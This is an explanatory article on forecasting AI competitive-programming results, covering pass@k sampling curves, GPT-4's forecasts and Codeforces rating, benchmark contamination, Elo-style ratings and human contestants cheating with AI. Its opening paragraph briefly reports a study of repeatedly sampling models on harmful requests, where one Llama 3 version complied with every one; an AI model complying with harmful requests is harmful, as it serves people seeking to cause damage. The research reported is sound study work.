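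Schaeffer and colleagues proved a general version of this result. Under mild conditions, the average follows a power law with exponent b if and only if the density of success probabilities near zero is proportional to p^(b−1). Easy problems don't affect the exponent. They tested the explanation on mathematics problems and on attempts to get models to comply with harmful requests. In both, individual failure rates fell exponentially, while the averages generally followed a power law. One version of Llama 3 was an exception. It complied with every harmful request within the allowed number of attempts, so it had no tail of very hard cases, and its average failure rate fell faster than any power law.

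A real contest is a fixed set of problems, so the power law eventually stops applying to it. Once the model has solved all the others, only the hardest problem matters. If each sample has a one-in-a-billion chance of solving that problem, a 90% chance of solving it takes about 2.3 billion samples. Bay and Yearick state that coverage of a whole benchmark tends towards 100% minus the share of problems the model can never solve.

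### Predicting the tail from small experiments

In principle, a forecaster should estimate the distribution of success probabilities near zero instead of extending the average. This is difficult because even after 10,000 failed samples, the forecaster cannot tell a tiny probability from zero.

In *Efficient Prediction of pass@k Scaling in Large Language Models*, Kazdan, Sullivan and colleagues (2025) took existing records of 10,000 attempts per problem, on CodeContests and two other datasets, and tried to predict the results from a small part of the data. Fitting a straight line on logarithmic axes did particularly badly and often predicted pass rates above 100%. The method of Schaeffer and colleagues, some of whom also worked on this study, consistently underestimated the pass rate for large numbers of attempts.

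One reason for such errors is that a small group of hard problems may barely affect the results of a short trial. Kazdan and colleagues describe a case in which the unsolved share is the sum of two power laws, one large and falling quickly, the other small and falling slowly. Suppose the unsolved share after k samples is 0.9/k + 0.01/k^0.1. Between one and ten samples, it falls from 91% to 9.8%. Extending that trend to a million samples gives 0.00014%, but the true figure is 0.25%, almost 1,800 times as high. This difference barely changes the average solve rate, but the slow term largely determines how many samples it takes to solve every problem.

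Their own method spends extra attempts on the problems with the fewest successes so far, and fits beta distributions, a flexible family, directly to the counts of successes and attempts. It gave the most accurate predictions across the models and problem sets they tried, but the longest test went only to 10,000 samples. The method also assumes that attempts are independent and have a fixed, non-zero chance of success, so it does not cover systems that revise a program after the judge rejects it.

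A heavy tail is not inevitable, either. *Don't Let Gains FADE*, a 2026 paper on training methods, proves that the unsolved share follows the same power law when enough problems have success probabilities near zero, but falls faster than any power law when such problems are sufficiently rare. A better model could therefore change the shape of the curve as well as shift it. If it turned nearly impossible problems into merely difficult ones, solving the last few percent would take far fewer samples.

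*DecompRL* (2026) offers a possible reason for the long tail. If a problem's difficulty is measured by the logarithm of 1/p, where 1/p is roughly the number of samples needed to solve it, the formula of Brown and colleagues implies that difficulty follows a Gumbel distribution, which often describes the largest of many random quantities. A problem might have several separate requirements, with the hardest one determining its overall difficulty. This is plausible for contest programs, which need a correct idea, a fast algorithm and an implementation without errors, but it is only an interpretation of the curve.

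Part of the apparent tail may also come from faulty tests. Brown and colleagues ran the supposedly correct Python solutions in CodeContests against the collection's own tests. For 35 of the 122 test problems with such solutions, at least one solution failed. Some tests accept only one of several valid answers, which can make a problem look much harder than it is, because a model may have to keep sampling until it happens to produce the expected answer.

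Tests that accept wrong programs cause the opposite error, which grows with sampling because each extra sample is another chance for a wrong program to pass. *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* (2024) raises this concern about unit tests in general. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (2026) reports that wrong outputs from stronger models pass fixed checks more often, and recommends remeasuring the error rate whenever the model changes.

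## GPT-4: a coding score predicted correctly and a contest rating that stayed low

AlphaCode's curve showed the effect of drawing more samples from one model, but it could not predict how good the next model would be. OpenAI tried to make that kind of prediction for GPT-4, the language model it released in March 2023. Before GPT-4 had finished training, OpenAI predicted how well it would write short Python functions, and the prediction was mostly right. However, the finished model's Codeforces rating was only 392, below the 5th percentile.

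### The forecast for short functions

OpenAI based the forecast on HumanEval, the set of simpler exercises on which Codex had scored 28.8% with one sample. It has 164 problems, each a short description of a Python function to write. One of the easiest is to write a function that adds one to every number in a list.

Achiam, Adler and colleagues (2023), in *GPT-4 Technical Report*, describe the method. They took smaller models, trained with at most a thousandth of GPT-4's compute, and measured how often each one solved each problem. They then fitted this formula:

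−mean(log p) = α·C^(−β)

Here p is a model's pass rate on one problem, the mean is taken over a set of problems, C is the training compute, and α and β are positive constants. The formula resembles the power law that Brown and colleagues later fitted to repeated sampling, but it uses compute instead of the number of samples.

Each tenfold increase in compute shrinks the left-hand side by the same factor. Suppose that, using natural logarithms, it is 4 for a model with a hundred-thousandth of the final compute, 3 for one with a ten-thousandth and 2.25 for one with a thousandth. The typical pass rates are then 1.8%, 5.0% and 10.5%. Each step multiplies the value by 0.75, so the three remaining steps to the full-sized model bring it to about 0.95, which gives a forecast typical pass rate of 39%.

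"Typical" here means the geometric mean, which gives hard problems a lot of weight. The three Codex success rates from the earlier pass@k example average 36%, but their geometric mean is only 9%. A single problem that a model never solves makes the geometric mean unusable, because it is calculated from logarithms and the logarithm of zero is minus infinity. Achiam and colleagues therefore kept only problems that every model in the comparison solved at least once, given many samples. They left out the 15 hardest problems and sorted the other 149 into six groups by difficulty, using the smaller models' results.

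They registered a prediction for each group before training ended in August 2022. The report plots the third-easiest group, for which the prediction was very accurate. Predictions for the other groups were almost as good. The main exception was the easiest group, on which GPT-4 did worse than predicted. That hardly matters for an average, but it would matter for a full solve, because failing any problem, easy or hard, rules one out.

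OpenAI made this successful forecast in advance, across a thousandfold gap in compute. But the forecast left out the 15 hardest problems, which count toward GPT-4's headline HumanEval score of 67.0%. Achiam and colleagues published no prediction for that score.

The formula also can't predict a ceiling below 100%, because it assumes that pass rates approach 100% as compute grows. *Pretraining Scaling Laws for Generative Evaluations of Language Models* (2025) uses a similar formula but adds a constant for errors that more compute can't remove. If that constant were 0.05, the solve rate would level off at about 95%, which would give roughly an even chance of solving every problem in a twelve-problem contest.

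### A rating of 392

To calculate GPT-4's Codeforces rating, OpenAI ran the model on ten recent contests of about six problems each, with ten attempts per problem. OpenAI then calculated the rating a contestant would settle at by repeating the same result. It simulated each contest 100 times and averaged the ratings.

GPT-4 solved nothing in about half of the simulations, which gave it a rating of zero in those. The other half must therefore have averaged about 780, and its best single contest rating was around 1300. The overall rating of 392 averages many complete failures with some modest results, so it doesn't show how GPT-4 usually performed.

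An informal test in live contests had a similar result. In *GPT-4 Rating*, the anonymous Codeforces user cf_chat_gpt (2023) reported submitting GPT's unedited programs in nine rated contests, using older models for the first three. The account's rating peaked at 797. It solved six problems, four in two contests of the easiest division and only one across six contests of the second-hardest division. Another nine programs passed the first tests but then ran out of time, as the obvious program for "Backspace" would.

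Those timeouts point to the main reason why the HumanEval forecast was of so little use for predicting contest results. A HumanEval description usually specifies what to compute, and a straightforward program is fast enough. In a contest, the difficult part is often finding an algorithm that isn't given in the problem statement. GPT-4's solve rate fell quickly as problems got harder on LeetCode, a site with practice problems for job interviews. According to Achiam and colleagues, it solved 31 of 41 easy problems (76%), 21 of 80 medium ones (26%) and 3 of 45 hard ones (7%).

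OpenAI could not have used the same method to forecast scores on hard contest problems. The method needs small models that solve every problem at least occasionally, and even GPT-3 had solved none of the competition problems in APPS, which left no curve to fit. The constants fitted to HumanEval would not carry over either, because they describe how pass rates rise on those particular problems.

GPT-4 also had only ten attempts at each problem, while AlphaCode used up to a million samples per problem to place near the middle of the field. GPT-4's low rating is therefore weak evidence about what a system built around it could have done with as many samples.

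### Ten old problems and ten new ones

GPT-4 looked much better on older Codeforces problems than on recent ones. In March 2023 Horace He, who had helped build APPS, tested it on some of the site's easiest problems and posted the result on Twitter. *Data Contamination Through the Lens of Time* (Roberts, Thakur and colleagues, 2023) quotes him as reporting that GPT-4 solved "10/10 pre-2021 problems and 0/10 recent problems". Most of GPT-4's training data ended in September 2021, so it could have seen solutions to the old problems but probably not to the recent ones.

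Luck is not a plausible explanation. If GPT-4 had been equally good at both sets, the chance of all ten successes falling among the ten old problems would have been 1 in 184,756. But the recent problems might have been harder, even though Codeforces classed them as equally easy.

Narayanan and Kapoor (2023), in *GPT-4 and professional benchmarks*, tested GPT-4 on easy problems from different parts of 2021. It regularly solved those from before 5 September but none from after 12 September, and problem-setters are unlikely to have changed their standards in one week. When they gave GPT-4 only a problem's title, it also produced a link to the contest where the problem had appeared, even though it had no internet access.

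Roberts and colleagues tested the idea on a much larger scale, with 6,738 Codeforces problems from before the cut-off and 1,378 from after it. They counted how often each problem's name or number appeared in public code on GitHub, as a rough measure of how often a model might have seen it. After allowing for difficulty, they checked whether this count predicted the share of tests that GPT-4's program passed.

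Before the cut-off, each one-unit rise in the logarithm of a problem's GitHub count went with 4.5% higher odds of passing a test. After the cut-off, the estimated effect was zero, with a 95% confidence interval from −1.4% to +1.4%. If popular problems were just easier for models, the association should have continued. The effect before the cut-off is small, however, so GitHub counts alone cannot account for a drop from ten out of ten to zero. On Project Euler, a site of mathematical puzzles with numerical answers, GPT-4 solved none of the 73 problems published after the cut-off.

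The blogger Chris Cundy also noticed the pattern and reported that GPT-4 memorized Project Euler answers. The slides for the conference version, *To the Cutoff... and Beyond?* (Roberts, Thakur and colleagues, 2024), credit both him and Horace He.

None of this undermines the rating of 392, because OpenAI used recent contests. OpenAI's check found no contamination in its Codeforces test, but found that 25% of HumanEval overlapped with the training data. The check searched the training data for three random 50-character snippets from each test problem. Narayanan and Kapoor point out that this would miss a problem with changed names and numbers. It could also miss a solution posted without the problem statement.

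### How contamination bends a trend line

Contamination is especially misleading in a forecast because it can grow from one model to the next. Older problems have had more time to spread across the web, and a later model has a later cut-off. Suppose that three models come out a year apart, and that each either recalls an old problem's solution or has the same chance of solving it as a new one:

| Model | Solve rate on new problems | Share of old solutions recalled | Solve rate on old problems |
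|---|---|---|---|
| First | 5% | 0% | 5% |
| Second | 10% | 30% | 37% |
| Third | 15% | 60% | 66% |

A straight line through the last column reaches 100% about one year after the third model, while a line through the new problems takes 17 years to get there. These numbers are invented, but APPS was exposed to this error. It came out in May 2021, four months before GPT-4's training-data cut-off, so all its problems were old when OpenAI trained GPT-4.

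Dated problem sets, like the one Li and colleagues used for AlphaCode, avoid this error and can also reveal contamination. *Test of Time* (2025) describes how researchers compare scores on problems from before and after a model's cut-off, and gives LiveCodeBench, a regularly updated collection of programming problems, as an example. A sudden drop suggests contamination. More recent models may not show such a drop. *InteractBench* (2026) found only gradual changes by problem year for six model configurations, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5. That is reassuring only if the comparison includes enough problems from after each model's cut-off, since otherwise the model may have seen the problems from every year.

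Dated collections have other weaknesses. They go out of date whenever developers train a new model, and when models are compared on different problems, a change in difficulty can look like progress. A new problem may closely resemble an old one, and *Uncheatable Eval* (2026) cites evidence that a recent publication date alone does not make a test set clean. Roberts and colleagues recommend releasing benchmark problems in stages. They consider private tests only a temporary solution that makes results harder for outsiders to examine.

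Testing a system during a live contest gives stronger protection. Ficek and colleagues ran theirs during IOI 2026 under the contestants' time limits and internet restrictions. Because a contest allows only one such run, luck can affect the score, so they later ran their standard version several times. It averaged about 522 points, close to the 535.4 that the specially adapted version scored live, so the live score was not a fluke.

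### Steinhardt's forecast for 2030

The statistician Jacob Steinhardt, another of the researchers behind APPS, made a much more ambitious forecast in *What will GPT-2030 look like?* (2023). His median expectation was that a large language model in 2030 would be "superhuman" at coding, hacking and mathematics. He preferred to forecast by measuring the past rate of progress and extending it, allowing for reasons why it might speed up or slow down. He argued that people tend instead to take the best current system and add whatever improvement feels reasonable.

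For coding, he cited GPT-4 beating a strong human baseline on LeetCode problems published after its cut-off. He acknowledged that GPT-4 did less well on Codeforces but noted that AlphaCode matched the median competitor there. On APPS, a method called Parsel had raised the best result from AlphaCode's 7.8% to 25.5%. He also cited the Metaculus forecast, which at the time gave 2027 as the median date for reaching 80% on APPS, and he thought a model with that score would outperform "all but the very best humans".

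The LeetCode comparison is stronger evidence than the APPS figures because it avoids the contamination that Horace He had found, while the APPS figures come from old problems. The jump from 7.8% to 25.5% is also a difference between two methods, not between two generations of one system. If the jump is treated as a year's progress, a straight line reaches 80% about three years later, in 2026. That is close to the Metaculus median, but the two estimates are not independent, since the Metaculus forecasters could see the same results.

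The forecast has held up well on contests and now looks cautious. One system has outscored every human at an IOI, and others have solved every problem of an elite contest, more than three years before 2030. The APPS question remains unresolved. Steinhardt's claim about coding in general is harder to score because he didn't define "superhuman" for it, though he did propose a test for mathematics, in which the model would compete with a university's mathematicians on five randomly chosen theorems. Contest results can't settle the wider claim about coding either, because even excellent scores don't answer Narayanan and Kapoor's earlier objection that tests designed for people reveal little about how a model will do in professional work.

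Steinhardt's method also depends heavily on which record of progress it extends. OpenAI gave GPT-3.5 a Codeforces rating of 260, so GPT-4's rating of 392 was a gain of 132 points over the previous model. At that pace, it would have taken about twenty more models to pass 3000, which only the strongest human contestants reach. Later models gained far more than 132 points at a time.

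## Codeforces ratings and the forecast of a top-ranked model by the end of 2025

In December 2024, OpenAI announced o3, a model with an estimated Codeforces rating of about 2700. A few weeks later, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the company might have the world's number one competitive programmer by the end of 2025. By that date, an OpenAI system had outscored every human team in one elite contest, but OpenAI had not shown that the system would rank first on Codeforces.

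Even ranking first would be weak evidence that a model can solve every problem in a contest. o3 missed at least one problem in each of the twelve contests that OpenAI used to estimate its rating, and a system that solved every problem would have no well-defined rating.

### How Codeforces computes a rating

Codeforces adapts Elo, the rating system used in chess, to contests with thousands of entrants. If contestants A and B have ratings R_A and R_B, the chance that A finishes above B is:

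P(A above B) = 1 / (1 + 10^((R_B − R_A)/400))

A contestant rated 200 points above another has a 76% chance of finishing ahead in a contest. A 400-point lead raises the chance to 91%, and an 800-point lead raises it to 99%. These chances depend only on the difference between the two ratings, so adding 1,000 points to everyone's rating would not change them.

The site's founder, MikeMirzayanov (2015), in *Open Codeforces Rating System [updated on October 2015]*, describes how a contest changes a rating. For each contestant, the site adds up every opponent's chance of finishing above that person, then adds one to get the expected place. Before one 2015 contest, the contestant tourist, rated 3503, had an expected place of about 1.7, while Petr, rated 3029, was expected to finish about 11th.

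After the contest, Codeforces takes the geometric mean of a contestant's expected and actual places, finds the rating that matches that expected place, and moves the contestant's rating halfway there. For example, a contestant rated 2300 faces 550 opponents, all rated 1900. Each opponent has a 1 in 11 chance of finishing higher, so the contestant's expected place is 51st. If the contestant comes 12th, the geometric mean is about 24.7, the expected place for a rating of about 2438. The contestant gains 69 points, half the difference between 2438 and 2300. Small corrections then keep ratings from inflating.

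*An Elo-like System for Massive Multiplayer Competitions* (2021) notes that these rules include ad hoc heuristics and have no Bayesian justification. The rules work well enough for ranking people who sometimes beat and sometimes lose to one another, but they fail for a contestant who always wins.

### How OpenAI estimated ratings for its models

OpenAI trained its o-series models, unlike GPT-4, to write out a long chain of reasoning before answering, using reinforcement learning that rewards correct answers. Its report on them, *Competitive Programming with Large Reasoning Models* (2025), describes simulations of twelve Codeforces contests held from December 2023 to August 2024. All were at the Division 1 level, for the site's stronger contestants, and took place after the cut-off for o3's training data.

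A model could submit ten programs per problem, and OpenAI counted the problem as solved if any of them passed the full tests. This is slightly generous, since human contestants see only the results of preliminary tests during a contest. Codeforces awards more points for faster solutions, which would favour a model that can work on every problem at once. OpenAI therefore gave the model the median score of the people who had solved the same problem after the same number of failed attempts. It used the total score to work out the model's place in each contest, then looked for the rating that made those places most likely. (The paper prints the win-probability formula without the "1 +", evidently by mistake, since that version can give probabilities above 100%.) OpenAI confirmed that the method recovered the known ratings of human contestants.

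When OpenAI first announced o3, it had published little of this. raoxj (2024), in *Performance Ratings vs Ratings of Solvable Problems for the Recent GPT Models*, asked how anyone should interpret the claimed rating, then 2727. The paper of February 2025 settled most of that question and gave these ratings:

| System | Rating | Percentile among contestants |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, without reasoning training | 808 | 11th |
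| o1-preview | 1258 | 62nd |
| o1 | 1673 | 89th |
| o1-ioi, with extra training on programming | 1807 | 93rd |
| o1-ioi, discarding programs that fail the public tests | 2092 | 96th |
| o1-ioi, with its full selection method | 2214 | 98th |
| o3, early version | 2724 | 99.8th |

OpenAI built o1-ioi for the 2024 International Olympiad in Informatics. Additional training raised its Codeforces rating 134 points above o1's, and a better way of choosing among its programs added another 407. The selection method resembled AlphaCode's in that people designed the steps for grouping and ranking programs.

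o3 did without that hand-designed method. It often wrote a slow but simple program of its own accord and compared its answers with those of its fast one. OpenAI still drew 1,162 samples per problem, however, and used a learned scoring function to pick ten. On one problem only six of the 1,162 samples were correct, so ten random picks would have included a correct one about 5% of the time. The scoring function put a correct program second. The rating of 2724 therefore belongs to o3 with many samples and a good way of choosing among them, and a single answer from o3 would have earned less.

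### What a rating of 2724 meant for full solves

OpenAI also published o3's results problem by problem. The model solved 73 of 102 problems across the twelve contests, or 72%. It did best in two contests, solving eight of nine problems in each. For 23 of the 29 problems it missed, none of the 1,162 samples was correct, so a better selection method could have raised the total by at most six. The 23 include all ten problems with a difficulty rating of 3500, the highest in the set.

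A problem's difficulty for humans only roughly predicted whether o3 would solve it. The model solved a problem rated 3400, on which 143 of its samples were correct, but failed on one rated 2000, on which only one was correct. A contestant's rating predicts their place in the standings well enough, but it is much less useful for predicting whether they will solve a particular problem.

First place on Codeforces does not require solving every problem. OpenAI compared o3 with people who had entered at least eight of the twelve contests, and the best of these contestants had average solve rates above 85%.

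### The compute curves

OpenAI says that its models consistently improved with more reinforcement learning and with more test-time compute, the computation a model spends while answering. The paper shows a rising curve for each, but both curves plot scores in competition mathematics. For Codeforces, the paper gives only the ratings of separate systems, without compute figures.

This leaves a forecaster with little to extrapolate from. OpenAI says it trained o3 with much more compute than o1, and the rating rose by 1,051 points. If that gain took ten times as much compute, another thousand points might have been feasible within a year, but not if it took a thousand times as much. The systems also differed in their training data and selection methods, so even exact compute figures would not have isolated the effect of scale.

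### Ratings in 2026

In February 2026, Google's *Gemini 3 Deep Think* announced a Codeforces rating of 3455 for its specialised reasoning mode. A later model card from DeepSeek, a Chinese laboratory, lists ratings of 3206 for its V4-Pro model at the strongest setting, 3168 for GPT-5.4 and 3052 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. The technical report, *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), places V4-Pro 23rd among human contestants. By September, *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) reported 3471 for a newer model.

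The highest figure comes from an agent, a model that uses tools over many steps. In July 2026, *竞赛编程Agent进入全球前十！南大、清华新模型CF rating超3500*, an article on the Chinese portal NetEase, reported that an agent from Nanjing and Tsinghua universities had a rating above 3500 and ranked in the world's top ten.

These ratings are not directly comparable because the laboratories measured them differently. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Deep Think Model Evaluation* (2026) used 222 problems of medium difficulty or above, from contests between April and October 2025, and allowed one attempt at each. It left out GPT-5.2 because the connection to OpenAI's model kept timing out. DeepSeek used 114 problems from 14 Division 1 contests between May and November 2025. It generated 32 programs per problem, drew ten at random and submitted them in random order, then averaged the rating over all such draws. Gemini's 3455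 may be more impressive than DeepSeek's slightly higher 3471, because a model with one attempt cannot recover from a careless error.

DeepSeek also graded V4 on tests that its own experts had written. If these were weaker than the official tests, some wrong or slow programs would have passed and raised the rating. V4-Pro's rating also differs between the two DeepSeek reports, from 3206 in the first to 3348 in the second. An updated model or a different set of contests could explain the gap, which is large compared with the differences between competing models.

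### Why the estimate fails for a system that always wins

Maximum likelihood gives a finite rating only if the model sometimes finishes below somebody. For a rough illustration, take twelve contests with 500 opponents each, all at 2200, which makes 6,000 comparisons between the model and a person. The best-fitting rating is the one at which the expected number of people above the model equals the actual number:

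| People who finished above the model, all contests together | Estimated rating |
|---|---|
| 4 | 3470 |
| 2 | 3591 |
| 1 | 3711 |
| 0 | no finite value |

Near the top, halving the number of people who finish above the model adds about 120 points to its estimated rating. One person's unusually good performance can therefore change the estimate by more than the gap between V4-Pro and GPT-5.4. If nobody finishes above the model, a higher rating always fits the results better, so whoever publishes a rating must choose a cap. Averaging separate ratings for each contest makes this worse, because a single first place makes the average infinite.

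Entering live contests would not solve the problem, because under the 2015 formulas someone who always comes first keeps gaining points. The formulas take the geometric mean of a contestant's expected and actual places. When the expected place is very close to 1 and the actual place is 1, using this mean roughly halves the expected number of people ahead. Halving that number corresponds to a rating about 120 points higher, and the formulas move the rating half of the way there. The winner gains about 60 points per contest, before the corrections for inflation, so after a while the rating mostly reflects how many contests the winner has entered.

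OpenAI and DeepSeek both copy the score of a median human solver, which they can't do for a problem that nobody solved. They could assign a score by convention, but solving the problem would still barely affect the rating of a system already in first place, since it cannot move up. A system that wins with eight problems out of nine gets the same place, and so the same rating, as one that wins with all nine.

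### Altman's forecast by rank

Altman made the forecast in a talk at the University of Tokyo in early 2025. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI CEO says merging LLM scaling and reasoning may bring new scientific*, he said that OpenAI's first reasoning model had ranked about millionth among the world's competitive programmers, a later model had ranked in the top 10,000, and o3 had ranked 175th. He said an internal benchmark now showed "around 50" and added that "maybe we'll hit number one by the end of this year".

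The first of these ranks does not fit the others. If 175th place is the 99.8th percentile, as in OpenAI's paper, the list contains roughly 90,000 people. o1, at the 89th percentile, would then be close to 10,000th, as Altman said. But o1-preview, at the 62nd percentile, would be about 33,000th, and the list would be too short to have a millionth place. Altman may have had a larger population in mind, or an earlier model. On a single list, the improvement before o3 was much smaller than his series suggests.

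Ranks also hide how far apart the best contestants are. The table below combines OpenAI's estimates with the Codeforces leaderboard from around December 2024:

| Step in rank | Ratings | Points gained | Points per place |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000th (o1) to 175th (o3) | 1673 to 2724 | 1,051 | 0.1 |
| 175th to 10th | 2724 to 3431 | 707 | 4 |
| 10th to 2nd | 3431 to 3747 | 316 | 40 |
| 2nd to 1st | 3747 to 3856 | 109 | 109 |

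Passing one person near the top of the Codeforces rankings takes about a thousand times as many rating points as it does in the middle. The internal model's rank of 50th corresponded to a rating of roughly 3,030, by interpolation. That put it about 310 points above o3, which was 125 places lower, and about 820 points below the leader, who was 49 places higher. A contestant rated 3,030 would finish above the leader in fewer than one contest in a hundred.

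Altman's series is more reasonable on a logarithmic scale. A tenfold improvement in rank corresponded to about 600 rating points between o1 and o3 and a little over 400 between tenth place and first, so a straight line in the logarithm of rank is not far from a straight line in rating. The rank had fallen from 175 to 50, a factor of 3.5, in less than two months. Three more improvements of that size at the same pace would bring it to about first place by the middle of 2025, so his end-of-year date allowed for some slowing down.

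The extrapolation was weak because it was based on a short period. The last two points came from the same few weeks, and one of them was an internal result that OpenAI had not published. The forecast also used "maybe" instead of a probability, so nobody can score it properly.

### What OpenAI had shown by December 2025

There is no public evidence that OpenAI reached number one in 2025, if "number one" means the top of the Codeforces rating list. Even the rating of 3455 that Google announced two months later, measured on contests from 2025, would have been ninth on the December 2024 leaderboard, about 400 points below the leader. A contestant that far behind finishes above the leader about 9% of the time.

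Results in other contests were more favourable. The Decoder's *An OpenAI AI model finished second in the AtCoder Heuristics World Finals* reports that a model lost to only one human finalist in July 2025, in a contest that OpenAI sponsored. The Decoder also reports that in September a system combining GPT-5 with an experimental model solved all twelve problems of the ICPC World Finals, one more than the best human team. That is a first place of a kind, but it was in one contest, and the human contestants competed in teams.

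The clearest win over the best individuals came after Altman's deadline. In July 2026, an OpenAI system beat every human finalist at the AtCoder World Tour Finals and solved all five algorithm problems, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's AI beats every human at AtCoder, a top competitive programming contest*. On the available evidence, Altman's forecast did not literally come true. Read more loosely, it either came true in September 2025 or was about seven months too early, which is still good for a guess based on a few internal numbers.

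Codeforces has banned AI from rated contests since September 2024, even for entrants outside the official competition. A model's place in its rankings can therefore only be estimated, and Codeforces itself could not have settled whether the forecast came true.

### The forecasts for winning a Codeforces contest

The ban also affected the Metaculus question that RyanBeck opened on 1 January 2024 about whether an AI would win a Codeforces contest that year. The 489 forecasters sensibly put the chance at 1%, since the best published system at the time was AlphaCode 2, which Google DeepMind placed above only about 85% of contestants. Even o3, which OpenAI announced less than two weeks before the end of the year, would have had only a 0.15% chance of finishing above the top-rated contestant.

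The "No" is a poor measure of how quickly models were improving. During 2024 the best published estimate rose from the 85th percentile to the 99.8th, and the question would have resolved the same way if the estimate had stopped at the 90th. A yes-or-no question with a very high threshold gives almost no warning until a system is close to meeting it. From September onwards, the outcome also depended on whether someone would break the site's rules.

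Manifold's *When will AIs be good at solving complex problems?* avoids the first of these problems by using a percentile. It resolves to the share of Codeforces users rated lower than the best automated agent, which may use at most $80 worth of computing per contest. If no eligible agent is on Codeforces, it resolves to 0%. At one point, traders had 45% for 2025, 59% for 2026 and 68% for 2027. These prices include the chance of a 0% resolution, so a low price doesn't mean that traders expected a mediocre model. If they expected any eligible agent to beat 99% of users, a price of 45% would imply about a 45% chance that such an agent would exist.

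### A problem that one contestant in 519 solved

By late 2026, publicly available models could apparently solve problems that almost no Division 1 contestants solved. 网易's *冠军熬到109分钟才过的题，GPT 12分钟交对，Claude先写暴力验自己* (2026) describes an informal test on a contest held on 21 November. Kevin114514, who was rated 3659 and won the contest, was the only one of 519 contestants to solve problem E2 in the two hours. Ten others, including those who came second and third, submitted programs for it that failed.

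In E2, two players each have a set of game pieces of various sizes. On each turn, a player either passes or uses one piece to attack an opposing piece, which removes the smaller of the two, or both if they are equal. Whoever runs out of pieces first loses, and the program must work out who wins if both play perfectly. With many pieces there are too many sequences of moves to try, so the solver has to find a rule that determines the winner directly.

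Five days after the contest, the testers gave the problem to three models, without internet access or follow-up questions. They also tried an easier problem, D, which 58 people had solved:

| Model | Tools on E2 | Time on D | Result on E2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | Could run commands but not write files | 6 min 51 s | Program after 12 min 31 s |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Could write files and run programs | 9 min 4 s | Program after 15 min 32 s |
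| Claude Opus 5.5 | None in its first run | 7 min 21 s | No program |

Kevin114514 solved E2 after 109 minutes and 52 seconds. That time isn't directly comparable with the models' times, because the contest had seven problems and each model worked on one at a time. Kevin114514 spent about the last 39 minutes on E2 alone, after solving an easier version of it, so it is perhaps fairer to compare the model's 12 minutes with somewhat more than 39 minutes for Kevin114514.

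Claude's failure was partly due to the set-up. After about seven and a half minutes, it produced a command to write a brute-force program and test a conjecture on the examples, but the command could not run because its tools were switched off. A harness can matter a lot even for a strong model, and this result is weak evidence of whether Claude could have solved the problem with the same tools as the others.

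The testers checked the two programs against a brute-force solver instead of submitting them to Codeforces. They found no errors in 10,000 small cases, in which each player had one to four pieces of sizes one to five. There are only 15,625 such positions, ignoring the order of the pieces, so the test probably covered a good share of them. For six large cases they had no known answers and could only check that the programs agreed. Both programs used the same rule, which first compares the players' largest pieces and then how many each has of that size, so their agreement would not reveal a flaw in the rule that appeared only in large games.

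The programs are probably correct, since a wrong rule for a game like this would usually fail on some small position. But the test covered only one problem, chosen because it was hard for people, with one run per model, so it doesn't establish a solve rate for such problems. The result is still a marked change from o3, which produced no correct program for any of the ten hardest problems in OpenAI's test, despite 1,162 samples for each.

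### How AI use changes the human baseline

Codeforces ratings compare a model with human contestants, some of whom now use models themselves. MikeMirzayanov announced the site's ban on using AI to solve contest problems in September 2024, just after OpenAI released o1-preview. Contestants may use AI to translate a problem statement or complete minor pieces of code, but they may not give it all or part of a problem to get a solution, or ask it to fix a rejected program.

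The rule is hard to enforce. The announcement relies on the site's existing method, which looks for contestants who submit matching code that was not public beforehand. But a model can write a different program for each user, and a contestant can rewrite the model's output. Mirzayanov replied to one such objection that the site could not strictly enforce every rule online, and that it also could not tell whether a contestant had secretly worked with a large team.

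Contestants have since reported seeing the effects of AI use. SirOcylder complained that one problem in Global Round 29 suited language models so well that many otherwise weak accounts solved it. Codeforces later rolled back the ratings. After the Good Bye 2025 contest, ink65536 rose from 3,141st to 3,017th place when Codeforces removed cheaters, and concluded that about 4% of the top 3,000 had used AI. ink65536 inferred that all 124 people removed had used AI, and any undetected users would add to the number. In *Enough Is Enough*, vn4k (2026) proposed an automatic system for flagging suspicious programs because the existing process depended heavily on community reports.

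Others think honest contestants will have to live with some cheating. Um_nik, who coordinated a controversial round, wrote that nobody can fully prevent cheating in online contests, and that no Codeforces rule requires authors to write problems that models cannot solve.

How much this distorts a model's rating depends on where the cheaters finish. An extra 4% of people above a contestant lowers the rating by only about ten points. At the top of the standings, a few cheaters matter much more. If ten honest people and forty undetected AI users finish above a model, the number above it is five times what it would be without the cheaters. In the approximation used earlier, that lowers the estimate for the contest by 400 × log10(5), or about 280 points. Honest contestants would also lose points to the cheaters, which would shift the rating scale over time.

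All the contests behind o3's rating took place before the ban, when public models were too weak to help much at the Division 1 level. DeepSeek and Google used contests from 2025, when contestants could consult much stronger models. The 482-point gap between o3 and V4-Pro therefore reflects both the models' improvement and any change in the human contestants, and the published ratings are not enough to separate the two.

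AtCoder plans to split its long heuristic contests into one division for people only and another in which contestants may use generative AI. For short heuristic contests, AtCoder's *Generative AI Rule Changes for Short AHCs* allows certain code-completion features from 29 August 2026, on the grounds that these do not replace a contestant's own ideas.

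## LiveCodeBench Pro: a score of zero on hard problems and what followed

In June 2025, six months after OpenAI announced o3's rating of about 2700, a group that included olympiad medallists published *LiveCodeBench Pro* (Zheng, Cheng and colleagues, 2025). They gave 20 models one attempt at each problem in a new collection, and all 20 scored 0% on the hardest tier. A score of zero gives little indication of when it will start to rise, though many readers took it as a sign of how far models had to go. The same models' other results suggested that the score might rise soon.

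### Problems and tiers

By 25 April 2025, Zheng and colleagues had collected 584 problems from Codeforces, the ICPC, the IOI, national selection contests and a few university contests. They saved each problem during its contest, before solutions appeared online. They left out LeetCode because its problems are easier and more likely to be in training data. The models had to answer in C++ and could not run their programs.

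The tiers follow Codeforces difficulty ratings. A problem is rated 2000 if a contestant rated 2000 has a 50% chance of solving it during the contest.

| Tier | Difficulty rating | GPT-4o | Gemini 2.5 Pro | o4-mini-high |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | Up to 2000 | 9.9% | 70.4% | 83.1% |
| Medium | Above 2000, up to 3000 | 0% | 25.4% | 53.5% |
| Hard | Above 3000 | 0% | 0% | 0% |

An "easy" problem typically takes a world-class contestant about 15 minutes. More than 99.9% of participants fail to solve a hard problem, and sometimes nobody solves it. The published easy and medium percentages are all consistent with sets of 71 problems, so the main results probably come from only part of the collection.

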